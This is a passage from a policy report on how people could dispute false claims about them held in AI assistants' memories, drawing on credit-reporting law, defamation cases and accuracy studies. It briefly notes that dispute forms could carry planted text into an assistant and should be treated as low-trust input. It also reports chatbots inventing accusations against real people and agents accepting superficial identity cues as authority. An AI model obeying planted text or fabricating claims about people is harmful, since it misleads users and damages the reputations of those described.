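A credit bureau may put a deleted item back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must notify the consumer within five business days of doing so. It must also have procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing by accident. An assistant badly needs such procedures, since it might reread the March conversation a week after the deletion and save the same note again. Marking the March message as off limits to the step that writes memories is better than keeping a list of things not to remember, because the list would itself preserve the accusation.

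Maya could type the claim again. The assistant could then ask her to certify it, as a credit bureau would ask a lender, but she doesn't have a lender's legal duties. If she is lying, she loses nothing by confirming it again.

### Whose conversation it is

Most of these steps reduce the user's privacy, because the note about Daniel is also part of a private conversation in which Maya asked for help. Hussain and colleagues describe the same overlap in real chat logs, where one journalist pasted WhatsApp messages containing other people's information into a chatbot to help draft an article. If everyone named in those messages could read what the assistant had kept, the journalist could hardly use the assistant for work.

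Research on shared accounts reviewed by Chen and colleagues offers some evidence of how people behave when others can read their chats. Users left out sensitive details, rewrote prompts, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts. People also later used private prompts about disagreements to confront each other. These people shared an account, so the effect might be weaker if a stranger had to apply for access. But someone asking for advice about a violent partner has far more to lose than someone hiding a prompt from a housemate.

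To avoid exposing Maya, a company has to give Daniel the same reply whether or not it holds a note about him. If it replies "We hold a note about you but can't release it", he learns that she, or somebody like her, has been talking about him, even though he hasn't seen the note. He learns the same thing from "We can neither confirm nor deny this" if the company uses that reply only when it has found a note.

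Checking identity solves only part of the problem. The U.S. Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers* requires "proper identification" before a bureau discloses a file. The Act allows stricter checks when a victim of identity theft asks a business for its records of the fraud. The business can demand a government identity card and a police report, and may refuse in good faith if it isn't highly confident about who is asking. An AI company should leave such checks to trained staff or ordinary software, because Chen and colleagues cite research in which agents treated superficial identity cues as proof of an owner's authority.

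However, a passport check would screen out impostors but not the former husband, because he is the man in the note, and people like him have the strongest motive to ask. The break-even rule for keeping a claim also applies to answering him. If an abuser could do 99 times as much harm with the answer as an honest subject would gain from it, the company should answer only if the chance that the person asking is an abuser is below 1%.

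### How credit reporting protects informants

Congress faced a milder version of this conflict when it passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. People needed to be able to see what was in their files, but neighbours and former employers might refuse to talk if the subject could find out what they had said. As a compromise, the Act lets agencies withhold the sources of information that they acquired solely for an investigative report and used for nothing else, but a consumer who sues under the Act can get the names through the court.

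Congress kept the exemption when it widened access to files in the 1990s. But a letter by William Haynes of the FTC's staff (United States Government, 1998) advised that an employer who plans to reject someone because of a report must first give that person a complete copy, including any sources named in it. Haynes suggested that agencies could avoid revealing a source by writing "a former employer" instead of a name.

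The 1970 compromise of disclosing a claim but hiding its source works only if several people could have made the claim. Gossip about Daniel from a neighbour in a large building could have come from any of 50 people, but only one landlord can say that he left her flat owing three months' rent. Most of what an assistant remembers about a user's relatives, colleagues and tenants would likewise reveal who said it. To hide the source, Maya's assistant would often have to hide the claim too.

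The Act also protects informants in a way that transfers better to AI memory. Someone who learns of a false item through these disclosures generally can't sue the furnisher for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence, unless the furnisher acted with malice or intent to injure them. The protection doesn't cover claims under the Act itself. A similar rule would protect Maya from such a suit if she had honestly mistaken which account Daniel paid into, but not if she had made up the debt.

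### Four ways to give Daniel a reply

There are at least four ways to let subjects challenge claims in an assistant's memory, and they differ mainly in who finds out about whom:

| Design | What Daniel learns | What Maya learns | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The contents of the note | That he has disputed it | Access to a credit file |
| Notice when a claim affects a decision | That somebody reported unpaid rent | That her friend may have to tell him | Notice of an adverse decision |
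| Blind challenge | Nothing about the note | Nothing for certain | None |
| Independent reviewer | That a review has finished | That she has to answer some questions | Impartial review of automated decisions |

The blind challenge and the independent reviewer are this report's own suggestions for AI memory. We found no published proposal for either, and nobody has tested them. Existing laws offer models for direct access and notice, but they don't cover one person's private notes about another.

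### Direct access

Daniel would gain the most if he could read the note. He could send evidence that addressed its exact words, and he would notice immediately if a claim was about another man. But Maya would lose the privacy of whatever she had said about him, and the company would have to make users' memories searchable by the names of the people in them.

The design is also the easiest to abuse. A controlling husband could ask every assistant company what it held about him to find out whether his wife was planning to leave. Employers could look for employees who had called them crooks. Exempting some topics wouldn't solve this, because a refusal would suggest that the company held something exempt.

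Direct access makes more sense for what a chatbot says to everyone. Andrews, in The Regulatory Review, would extend the Act's duty to reinvestigate disputes to public AI systems. He begins with Robby Starbuck, an activist who sued Google in October 2025 after its chatbot repeatedly made false accusations against him, including of sexual assault. Starbuck could find out what the chatbot said by asking it, and the privacy of users' conversations was no obstacle to correcting it.

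### Notice when a claim affects a decision

A duty to give notice would not apply to most notes, only to those about to cause someone a loss. Colorado has just passed a law on this pattern for automated systems, covering technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

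According to ZwillGen, a law firm, a business must notify a person within 30 days if such a system contributes to an adverse outcome. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and offer a way to find out more, including the types and sources of personal data involved. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law, the person also has the right to correct factual errors and to ask for meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

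An informal chat between Maya and her assistant probably would not count under such a law. A developer could still apply the law's principle by having the assistant decline to recommend against a named applicant unless the person deciding agrees to let him respond. The assistant could also draft the message: "A previous landlord says you left owing rent. Is that right?" Sending this before the decision would be much better for Daniel than Colorado's 30 days. The FTC staff's letter shows that American employers already have to give people a copy of the report before acting on it.

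Even if the notice didn't name Maya, Daniel would guess who the previous landlord was. She could avoid that by not passing the claim on, which seems a fair choice to give her. The weakness is that she could evade notice by describing the question as being about her own flat, or her friend could ignore the draft. Notice could also put a victim at risk, so it should apply to decisions such as letting a flat or hiring someone, and never to a user's plans for her own safety.

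### A blind challenge

In a blind challenge, Daniel would tell the company which claim he rejects without learning whether any user has made it:

1. He fills in a form with his name, his connection to the person he thinks may have described him, the claim he disputes and any evidence.
2. The company checks his identity and sends the same receipt that everyone gets.
3. Nothing more happens until an assistant is about to use an adverse claim. Ordinary software then compares that claim with the forms on file.
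4. If one matches, the assistant rereads the original message, checks that it has the right person and asks the user a neutral question before it goes on.

In November, Maya's assistant might ask her, "Has this debt been paid since March?" Her answer could reveal an honest mistake. If someone had used a document to plant the claim, she would say that she had never mentioned a debt. If the applicant were a different Daniel Ortiz, he would say on his form that he had never rented from her. Matching on his connection to the user is also more precise than filtering a person's entire name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) says that one complainant under European data law reported receiving such a filter from OpenAI.

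The question could tell Maya that Daniel had objected, unless the assistant sometimes asks it for no particular reason. If a share *c* of adverse claims faces a challenge, and the assistant also asks about a random share *v* of the rest, the probability that a question reflects a real challenge is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*v*)

If *c* is 1% and the assistant asks no random questions, Maya can be certain that a question means Daniel challenged the claim. If the assistant also asks about 10% of unchallenged claims, the probability that he did falls to about 9%. Asking about all of them would lower it to 1%, but then Maya would get the question whether or not Daniel submitted the form. Asking more random questions therefore hides his challenge better but reduces its effect on whether she is asked.

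A credit reporting rule and a research recommendation resemble parts of this design. If a credit bureau deletes a disputed item within three business days, it doesn't have to send the usual dispute notice to whoever supplied the item, though it must still report the deletion. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which studied how AI companions should use memories, recommends that a companion ask permission before raising a subject, without revealing what it has stored. That recommendation protects users, and the researchers didn't test it separately.

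Maya would lose some convenience and get some pointless questions. A liar could still get past the question, unless the assistant also considered Daniel's evidence. Considering it would create another risk, because the form lets a stranger send text to someone else's assistant. The company would have to use fixed fields, keep attachments away from the model, and treat every form as outside content with the lowest level of trust. It should also exempt notes that the user needs for her safety. Otherwise, a husband could file a form, and his wife would have to tell the assistant again that he hit her when all she wanted was to arrange a handover.

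### An independent reviewer

Someone who sees only one side's evidence is unlikely to catch a lie. The company could let an outside reviewer read Maya's note and Daniel's evidence without showing either of them the other's material. If Daniel's bank record showed three payments into an account in Maya's name, the reviewer could have the note corrected or blocked. Courts play a loosely similar role in credit reporting, where they can make an agency disclose sources it may otherwise keep secret.

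*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a standard for such reviews of AI-backed decisions. People should know how to ask for one, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The explanation is difficult here because telling Daniel "We removed the note because you proved that you paid" reveals that there was a note. The reviewer could instead send everyone the same closing letter and publish how many reviews led to a change in total, which would let outsiders judge the process without exposing any one user.

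A stranger would read what Maya believed was private, and she would probably have to answer questions that made her suspect Daniel. An abuser could demand repeated reviews to wear his victim down. The reviewer would need the power to refuse him, and should leave a safety note in place unless strong evidence shows it is false. Reviewing would also take time and judgment, and a company that paid as little for it as O'Hanlon did could expect reviews as poor as the report on Millstone.

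## Putting duties on those who supply claims and those who store them

A right to dispute leaves most of the work to Daniel. The law could instead make Maya responsible for what she tells her assistant, or make the company responsible for what the assistant does with it. In credit reporting, Congress imposed duties on the bureaus in 1970 and on furnishers, the lenders and others who supply information to the bureaus, in 1996.

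### The defences that credit bureaus used before 1970

In December 2025 James Andrews argued in The Regulatory Review that AI companies now defend themselves much as credit bureaus did before the FCRA. His example was Google, which was asking a Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit over its chatbot's false accusations:

| Issue | Credit bureaus before 1970 | Google's response to Starbuck |
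|---|---|---|
| Publication | They only compiled what others told them | Users triggered the statements by asking questions |
| Reliance | They denied that anyone had relied on the reports | Starbuck could not name anyone who saw or relied on the statements |
| Checking | They could not verify their sources | The tools were experimental and warned users about errors |
| Fault | They had not acted with malice | Starbuck, a public figure, could not show "actual malice" |

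Courts routinely accepted the bureaus' arguments, partly because of a doctrine called qualified privilege, which protects people who pass on information in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it. A consumer who had lost a job over a false report therefore had to prove malice, which is hard when the company was only careless.

The FCRA bypassed defamation law and gave bureaus duties that do not depend on their intentions. Andrews wants a similar law for AI that would place responsibility on whoever can verify a claim. A licensed news archive or medical database would resemble a furnisher, because it keeps records and can check them. If information has no accountable source, as with most text scraped from the web, the AI company that gathered it would be responsible for it.

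This fits Starbuck's case well, because he says the chatbot made up both the accusations and their sources. Maya's claim does have a source, and she is the person best able to check it. But if she is lying, the principle still makes her responsible for verifying the claim.

### From bureaus to furnishers

The 1970 Act did not require a lender to investigate when a bureau asked whether a disputed item was correct, even though many of the errors had started with lenders. According to EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, Congress amended the Act in 1996 because reports still contained errors and were hard to correct.

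Those amendments created the furnishers' duties that now appear in § 1681s–2 of the U.S. Code. Congress added the requirement for accuracy procedures in 2003, as the amendment notes show, although Andrews dates it to 1996 as well. Congress also tightened the main rule in 2003. The rule had barred furnishers from reporting information if they knew it was wrong or consciously avoided finding out, and it now bars them if they know or have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is wrong.

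| Furnisher's duty | When it applies | Can the consumer sue under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to report information it has reasonable cause to think is wrong | Whenever it reports, with an exception for furnishers that give consumers an address for complaints | No |
| To correct its own errors | When a regular furnisher finds that something it reported is wrong or incomplete | No |
| To mark an item as disputed | When the consumer has disputed it with the furnisher | No |
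| To tell a customer about negative information | When a financial institution sends it to a national bureau, or up to 30 days later | No |
| To have procedures for accuracy | At all times | No |
| To investigate a dispute from the consumer | In circumstances set by regulation | No |
| To investigate a dispute from a bureau | When the bureau passes it on | Yes |

The exception in the first row is surprisingly generous, because it exempts any furnisher that clearly gives consumers an address for complaints from the "reasonable cause" rule. Instead, the furnisher must not report an item that is in fact wrong after the consumer has told it so at that address. It must still correct errors that it finds itself. For furnishers without such an address, the consumer's word alone does not count as reasonable cause, so Daniel's denial would not be enough, though his bank record might be.

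The last column comes from a clause that exempts every duty in the table, except the duty to investigate disputes sent by a bureau, from the Act's two provisions for private lawsuits. Only federal and state officials can enforce the exempted duties. A consumer who complains only to the lender therefore cannot sue under the Act if the lender ignores him.

Suppose a bank wrongly reports in March that Daniel has defaulted on a loan, and he loses a flat in April because of it. In May he disputes the item through a credit bureau. He can sue the bank if it investigates badly, but if it corrects the item within the 30 days, he generally cannot sue it under the Act over the lost flat. Protect Borrowers' *Big Data & Big Errors* (2021) calls this a "free pass" and argues that it gives furnishers little incentive to get their reports right the first time.

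One reason to limit lawsuits is that lenders choose whether to send information to the bureaus, and some might stop if every error could bring a claim for damages. But the compromise works only if consumers can see their files and start disputes, so a law that copied only the last row of the table would do almost nothing for Daniel.

### Who the furnisher is when Maya talks to her assistant

A bank makes a good furnisher because the bureau knows who it is, it reports regularly and it keeps account records. Other sources of a claim about Daniel may have none of these qualities:

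| Source | Known to the company? | Supplies claims regularly? | Has records to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maya's letting agent | Only if Maya names the agent | Perhaps to Maya | Probably |
| Maya | Usually, through her account | No | Perhaps bank statements |
| An anonymous web page | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| The assistant's own inference | Yes, the company runs it | Yes | Only what the assistant used |

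Good records don't guarantee that a furnisher has the right person. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Oleksandr Panchenko says that an identity thief opened a credit card in his name and ran up a debt, which the bank then reported to all three major credit bureaus. He discovered this only after he moved from Ukraine to the United States in 2023.

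A private individual could in theory be a furnisher. The FTC's *Notice to Furnishers of Information* says the Act's duties fall on "all persons" who furnish information to a bureau, and the Act defines a person to include an individual. If the company behind Maya's assistant counted as a bureau, the Act would bar her from reporting information she has reason to think is wrong. She would break that rule by inventing the debt, but not by forgetting about an old account.

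However, the duty to correct errors would probably not apply to her, because it covers only people who regularly supply information in the ordinary course of business. If Daniel paid in June, she could leave the March note unchanged. This exemption is misplaced, because a note like hers is more likely to go out of date than a lender's record.

Andrews's principle is more useful if it assigns responsibility for particular checks instead of for the whole claim. In *Cortez*, the court weighed the harm that a check would prevent against its cost. Suppose that a false note would do Daniel $2,000 of harm:

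| Check | Fall in the chance of harm | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest Maya looks through her bank accounts | 5 percentage points | $100 | $5 |
| A lying Maya says that she has looked | None | $0 | $5 |
| A company employee reads the note without seeing her accounts | 1 point | $20 | $60 |
| Software records whether the claim came from Maya or from a file | 0.1 points | $2 | Less than 1 cent |
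| The assistant asks whether the applicant once lived in her flat | 3 points | $60 | $1 |

The figures are invented, but they suggest a sensible division of labour. Maya should check the payment, because nobody else can do so easily. The company should record where the claim came from and check that the assistant has identified the right man. Having employees read every complaint about a tenant would waste effort and expose Maya's private conversations to them for little benefit.

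A lying Maya needs a reason to stop. If she gains *G* from the lie, somebody has a chance *d* of catching her, and the penalty is *F*, a penalty deters her only if

*dF* > *G*

If the lie is worth $100 to her and she has a 1% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than $10,000 to deter her. A fine that large would also frighten honest users, who might stop asking for help with difficult people. Increasing the chance of detection would do more good, but someone would have to tell Daniel about the claim.

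When a claim comes from a web page or an inference, Andrews's fallback rule would leave the company responsible. The company could meet that duty by finding a source that can confirm the claim, or by not using the claim. It might well choose not to use it, as credit bureaus did with neighbours' opinions.

### Why private notes are not consumer reports

A more basic objection to putting these duties on Maya or the company behind her assistant is that she told a tool something about her own life and later got it back, whereas a bureau sells information about strangers to businesses. If she had written the same sentence in a diary, nobody would expect the diary's maker to investigate it.

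The FCRA's definitions largely support this objection. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681a*, information is a consumer report only if it comes from a consumer reporting agency and bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Somebody must also use it, expect to use it or collect it to help decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the Act permits.

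The advice in November meets the first two conditions, since unpaid rent reflects on Daniel's reputation and the friend is deciding whether to let him a flat. The third is the obstacle, because an agency must regularly assemble or evaluate information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties", and must do so for fees or dues, or as a non-profit cooperative. The company may charge Maya a subscription, but its purpose is to help her with her own affairs. When the assistant repeats Maya's claim back to her, no third party receives a report.

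The Act also excludes reports that contain only information about dealings between the subject and the person making the report. So if Maya told her friend about Daniel's rent, that would not be a consumer report. The exclusion would not cover the neighbour's rumour that Daniel stole from his employer, because Maya had no part in those events, but passing on one rumour wouldn't make her a consumer reporting agency.

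European law sets the boundary differently. Article 2 of the GDPR exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity", which would normally cover a woman's notes about a quarrel with her sister. But under the regulation's introductory text, the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial activity. Maya lets out a flat for money, so her notes on her tenants may not qualify.

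Under that text, the exemption also does not cover companies that provide the means for people's private activities. An AI company can therefore have duties in Europe over a note even if the user who made it has none. Those duties include keeping personal data accurate, but the exemption doesn't specify how to do so without letting the sister read the notes.

### When the notes leave a private account

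The objection is weaker when other people use the memory. Suppose Daniel works in a shop where all the managers share one assistant. One manager tells it she suspects him of taking money from the till. Months later, another asks it whether to promote him, and the assistant brings up the theft. The second manager didn't make the accusation and may not know who did, so the comparison with a diary no longer works.

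Promotion is an employment purpose under the FCRA, but the Act might still not apply because the shop is using information about its own dealings with its employee. The result would be less clear if the software supplier added information from Daniel's former employers. In Europe, the shop could not rely on the household exemption.

An agent raises a different problem because it can pass claims on without the user's involvement. If Maya's agent only sorts applications for her own flat, it is still her tool. If it also answers questions from other landlords' agents, Daniel's alleged debt could reach a hundred landlords before Maya notices. One such answer wouldn't make anyone a consumer reporting agency, but a company that arranged these exchanges for thousands of landlords would look much more like one, particularly if it charged for them.

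Even a free service might qualify, because the definition includes non-profit cooperatives. For example, a group of landlords who regularly pooled notes on tenants in a shared memory could count as an agency without selling anything. A company that sold landlords a report on Daniel would be doing what tenant-screening firms already do under the Act.

| Use of the memory | Would the FCRA apply? | Would the household exemption protect the user? |
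|---|---|---|
| Maya's notes about her sister | No | Yes |
| Maya's notes about tenants | Probably not | Probably not |
| An employer's shared notes about its own staff | Probably not | No |
| Landlords' agents regularly exchanging notes | Possibly | No |
| Reports on tenants sold to landlords | Yes | No |

A company can also dispute which category it falls into, as Eightfold is doing in the 2026 lawsuit over its profiles of job applicants. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the plaintiffs say the company gathers data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells employers such as Microsoft and Chevron tools for ranking candidates. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gives applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before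 anyone at the employer reads their applications.

Eightfold denies that it scrapes social media, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the Act does not cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the court may also have to consider the exclusion for first-hand dealings.

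The case was still open on 1 October, when Mills (2026) described it in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as a test of whether the Act covers AI scoring tools. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle that question. Andrews, who wants wider duties on AI companies, also prefers a new statute to having courts stretch old doctrines.

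If Eightfold wins on the ground of internal use, the Act is even less likely to cover an ordinary assistant. If Eightfold loses, the ruling would not necessarily apply to Maya's assistant, especially if it lost because it collected information from elsewhere. But the two would be harder to distinguish if her assistant searched the web for Daniel, combined the results with her note and scored him as a tenant.

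### What defamation law requires

Defamation law could apply where the FCRA does not, because the defendant doesn't have to be a consumer reporting agency. But somebody must make a false and damaging statement about the subject to another person, and in the United States the subject must normally also prove some degree of fault. Two American lawsuits show how important those requirements are.

The first case began in 2023, after ChatGPT suggested in answer to a journalist's question that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that a Georgia judge let Walters's case against OpenAI proceed in January 2024. OpenAI won before trial in May 2025.

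In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), explains why Walters lost. The evidence did not support his claim that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have believed the answer, and it confirmed that ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

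Starbuck had complained to Google before suing. In December 2023 and February 2024, he posted on X about false statements by its chatbot, Bard, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements from the following weeks, including that he had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true.

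Google argued instead that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements. He replied that two people had asked him about such accusations, and that output from Google's AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on output from an AI he accused of constantly making things up. He also cited output saying that Google had designed the AI to damage political opponents of Google's executives. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this unusual way of trying to prove malice.

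On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. The standard was low, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and has to read the facts in the plaintiff's favour. Starbuck will need better evidence later, because the chatbot could have invented the number of users as well as the criminal record. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that point. It does show that Google's defences don't automatically end a case at the outset, which makes defamation law look slightly less hopeless than Andrews suggested.

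Starbuck's letters may matter most in deciding fault. As a public figure, he has to prove that someone responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the false statements to people who could have stopped them but did nothing. A company that did not foresee an error can therefore be at fault if it ignores the subject's warning.

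Daniel is a private individual, so he would probably have to prove only negligence, but he would struggle to show that the company had told anyone. If Maya supplied the claim, the assistant only repeated it to her, and she told her friend herself. Daniel could sue Maya for that under existing law if he found out.

Defamation law suits the planted claim better, because the assistant gives a false statement about Daniel to someone who did not make it. For the same reason, it also suits cases where the assistant invents an accusation, or where one manager's suspicion reaches another through a shared memory.

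The company might then argue that it only hosts what others write. Section 230, a US law, gives online platforms broad immunity for content that their users provide. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards report a scholarly consensus that chatbots should not receive this immunity, because a user who asks a question is requesting information, not providing it. That reasoning is harder to apply to persistent memory, because Maya did provide the sentence about Daniel. A company that returned her sentence unchanged would have a stronger case for immunity than one whose model had invented it. The case would be weaker if the assistant had turned her remark into a claim that Daniel never pays his rent.

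Binns and Edwards also trace a change in how English courts treat automation. In 2009 a judge held that Google was not the publisher of defamatory snippets in its search results, even after a complaint, because software produced them without human review. The Court of Appeal later held that Google could become a publisher of material it hosted once it had received notice. Binns and Edwards consider the 2009 reasoning doubtful now, because companies design and tune their systems carefully for profit.

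Naming a source does not protect the subject if the assistant misreports what the source says. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over the AI summaries in its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that one summary described him, "according to Wikipedia", as serving a life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not say so. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint the following month to add later statements. The allegations are still unproven.

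### Checking before publication in *Russmedia*

The duties that help Starbuck or a consumer dissatisfied with a credit bureau mostly begin with a complaint. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, required one kind of company to act before anyone complains. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerned Russmedia, which runs a Romanian classified ads website.

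In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's website that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed that decision because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host, and a higher court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

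The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement. A user had written it, but it reached the public only because of the marketplace. Before publishing an advertisement, such a company has to:

1. identify whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life;
2. verify whether the advertiser is the person whose data it contains;
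3. if not, refuse to publish it unless the advertiser can show that the person has explicitly consented or that another GDPR exception applies.

The company must also take security measures against the copying of published advertisements that contain sensitive data. It can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for hosts. The Romanian courts still have to decide the woman's case in line with this ruling.

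None of these steps involves checking whether the advertisement is true. If the advertiser is not the person described, even an accurate statement needs consent or another exception. This avoids having to decide whose account to believe, but it makes the rule much closer to excluding claims than to checking them.

The judgment doesn't directly help Daniel, because unpaid rent isn't sensitive data in this sense and Maya's note isn't public. An article on LexBlog warns against drawing broad conclusions from a case about a severe breach of privacy on a marketplace. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies and busy platforms can realistically carry out the checks.

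They would be harder still to justify for a private assistant. A woman who looks after her mother might want it to remember that her mother has dementia and which medicines she takes. The note would contain her mother's health data, and her mother may no longer be able to consent. A rule that stopped the assistant from saving the note would do nothing to protect the mother's reputation and could harm her care.

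The Court placed the check at the point where a claim becomes available to other people, and that part of the judgment does carry over. A developer could do the same when a user moves her notes into a shared workspace or lets an agent answer outside enquiries. Ordinary software could hold back each accusation about a named person until the user had reviewed it and chosen to share it. Maya could then keep a private note about Daniel's rent without it reaching other landlords just because she had changed a setting.

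## How often records about people are wrong

How strict these rules should be depends partly on how many claims about people are false, and no one appears to have published a measurement of this for AI memory. Researchers have studied credit reports for decades, but their estimates of the share with errors range from under 1% to 79%, largely because they counted different things.

### What the FTC measured

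In 2003 Congress told the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports, and the FTC published the main results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). The FTC drew a random sample of about 200,000 people from the three big bureaus' files and mailed invitations to about 28,500 of them. People with low credit scores replied less often, so the FTC invited more of them and offered them $75 instead of $25. Usable results came from 1,001 people, whose credit scores closely matched the national distribution.

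Nearly all participants reviewed a report from each bureau, for a total of 2,968 reports. A trained helper went through the reports with each participant by phone and could clear up misunderstandings, such as an account listed under an unfamiliar company name. If something still looked wrong, the helper judged whether it was "potentially material", meaning the kind of information that affects credit scores. A late payment, a debt in collection or somebody else's account counted, but a misspelt name or an old address did not.

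The helper then prepared dispute letters for the participant to sign and post. At least eight weeks later, the team obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. FICO, which produces the most widely used credit scores, recalculated each score from a saved copy of the original report, altering only the disputed items. A score based on the new report would also have reflected other changes in those weeks, such as a new loan.

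| Result | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially material error to dispute | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed the report | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7%) |
| Score rose into a cheaper band for car loans | 52 (5%) | 65 (2%) |

These four error rates measure different things. The 26% is based on what people believed after talking to a helper. The 21% is based on how the bureaus responded, and includes 109 people who got only some of their disputed items changed. Counting only the 97 people whose disputes all led to changes would give 10%. The 13% is lower because a score depends on the whole file, so removing one mistake may not change the score.

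The 5% figure comes closest to measuring harm, because it counts people whose corrected score could have got them a lower interest rate on a car loan. In May 2012 FICO put the rate on a five-year loan at 3.7% for people with the best scores and 17.3% for those with some of the worst, so moving to a better band could save a borrower a lot of money. But for more than half of the 129 people, no score changed by 20 points or more.

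The study applies less directly to Daniel's situation. It covered the reports that lenders use, not the reports on character and reputation that landlords and employers may buy. It also treated a wrong name as immaterial, which makes sense for a credit score but not for an assistant that finds people by name.

### Why other studies found more or fewer errors

A year earlier, the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC, 2011), a think tank, had announced that less than 1% of credit reports had errors that could hurt consumers. The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, calls that study "independent", although the FTC notes that CDIA paid for it. Two surveys by Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, found much higher error rates.

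| Study | Who took part | Who looked for errors | Main result | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2012 | 1,001 people, matched to national credit scores | Participant and trained helper | 26% of people had a potentially material error to dispute | Formal disputes |
| PERC, 2011 | 2,338 people, matched to the census | Participant with a written guide | 19% of reports had a possible error of any kind | Formal disputes |
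| Consumer Reports, 2021 | Nearly 6,000 volunteers | Participant | 34% of people reported an error of any kind | None |
| Consumer Reports, 2024 | About 3,250 volunteers who had checked a report | Participant | 44% of people reported an error of any kind | None |

The FTC and PERC both arrived at a figure of about 19% of reports, but only PERC's included wrong names and addresses. When PERC counted only possible errors that could affect a score, its figure fell to 12%.

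Sampling explains part of the remaining gap. PERC didn't match its participants to the national distribution of credit scores, and 53% of them had scores above 800 on the scale it used, compared with 42% of people nationally. People with high scores tend to have fewer errors. PERC's participants also had to write their own disputes, and about a third of those who found a possible error never confirmed sending one. In the FTC study, 91% of the people with prepared letters confirmed mailing them.

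Turner, Varghese and colleagues, who had worked on the PERC study, tried to correct for this in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (2013). In their original results, 3.1% of reports gained a higher score after a dispute. If the people who didn't dispute had done so and succeeded as often as those who did, the figure would have been 6.4%, close to the FTC's 6.6%. The FTC doubts that assumption, because 61% of the people who decided not to dispute said the error was too minor or they weren't sure it was an error.

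In a reply to its critics, PERC argued that helpers could also distort the results. Helpers might deter people who value their privacy, and some participants might call a real debt an error rather than admit to it. The first problem seems small, since about 4% of the people invited took part in each study. The second is harder to dismiss, because the bureaus changed 70% of the reports that the FTC's participants disputed and 86% of those that PERC's participants disputed. The helpers may therefore have encouraged some weaker disputes.

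The error rate also depends heavily on whether people or reports are counted. In an example from Turner and colleagues, ten people have three reports each, and two of them each find an error in one report. The error rate is 20% of people but only 6.7% of reports. American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says* wrongly described PERC's 0.93% of reports as a share of consumers. In the FTC study, a correction raised the score by 25 points or more on 2% of reports, but about 5% of people had at least one such report. The industry could therefore welcome the results in a press release, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, while an FTC official called them "eye-opening numbers".

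The Consumer Reports figures are harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the volunteers were right. Consumer Reports (2021) says almost 6,000 people signed up and reported what they found between 1 February and 1 April 2021. Ejaz (2021) told Congress that 29% of them reported wrong personal information and 11% wrong account information. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), those figures were 34% and 27%. The second survey asked about debts that people "believe" to be incorrect, including accounts they didn't recognise, some of which helpers like the FTC's could have explained.

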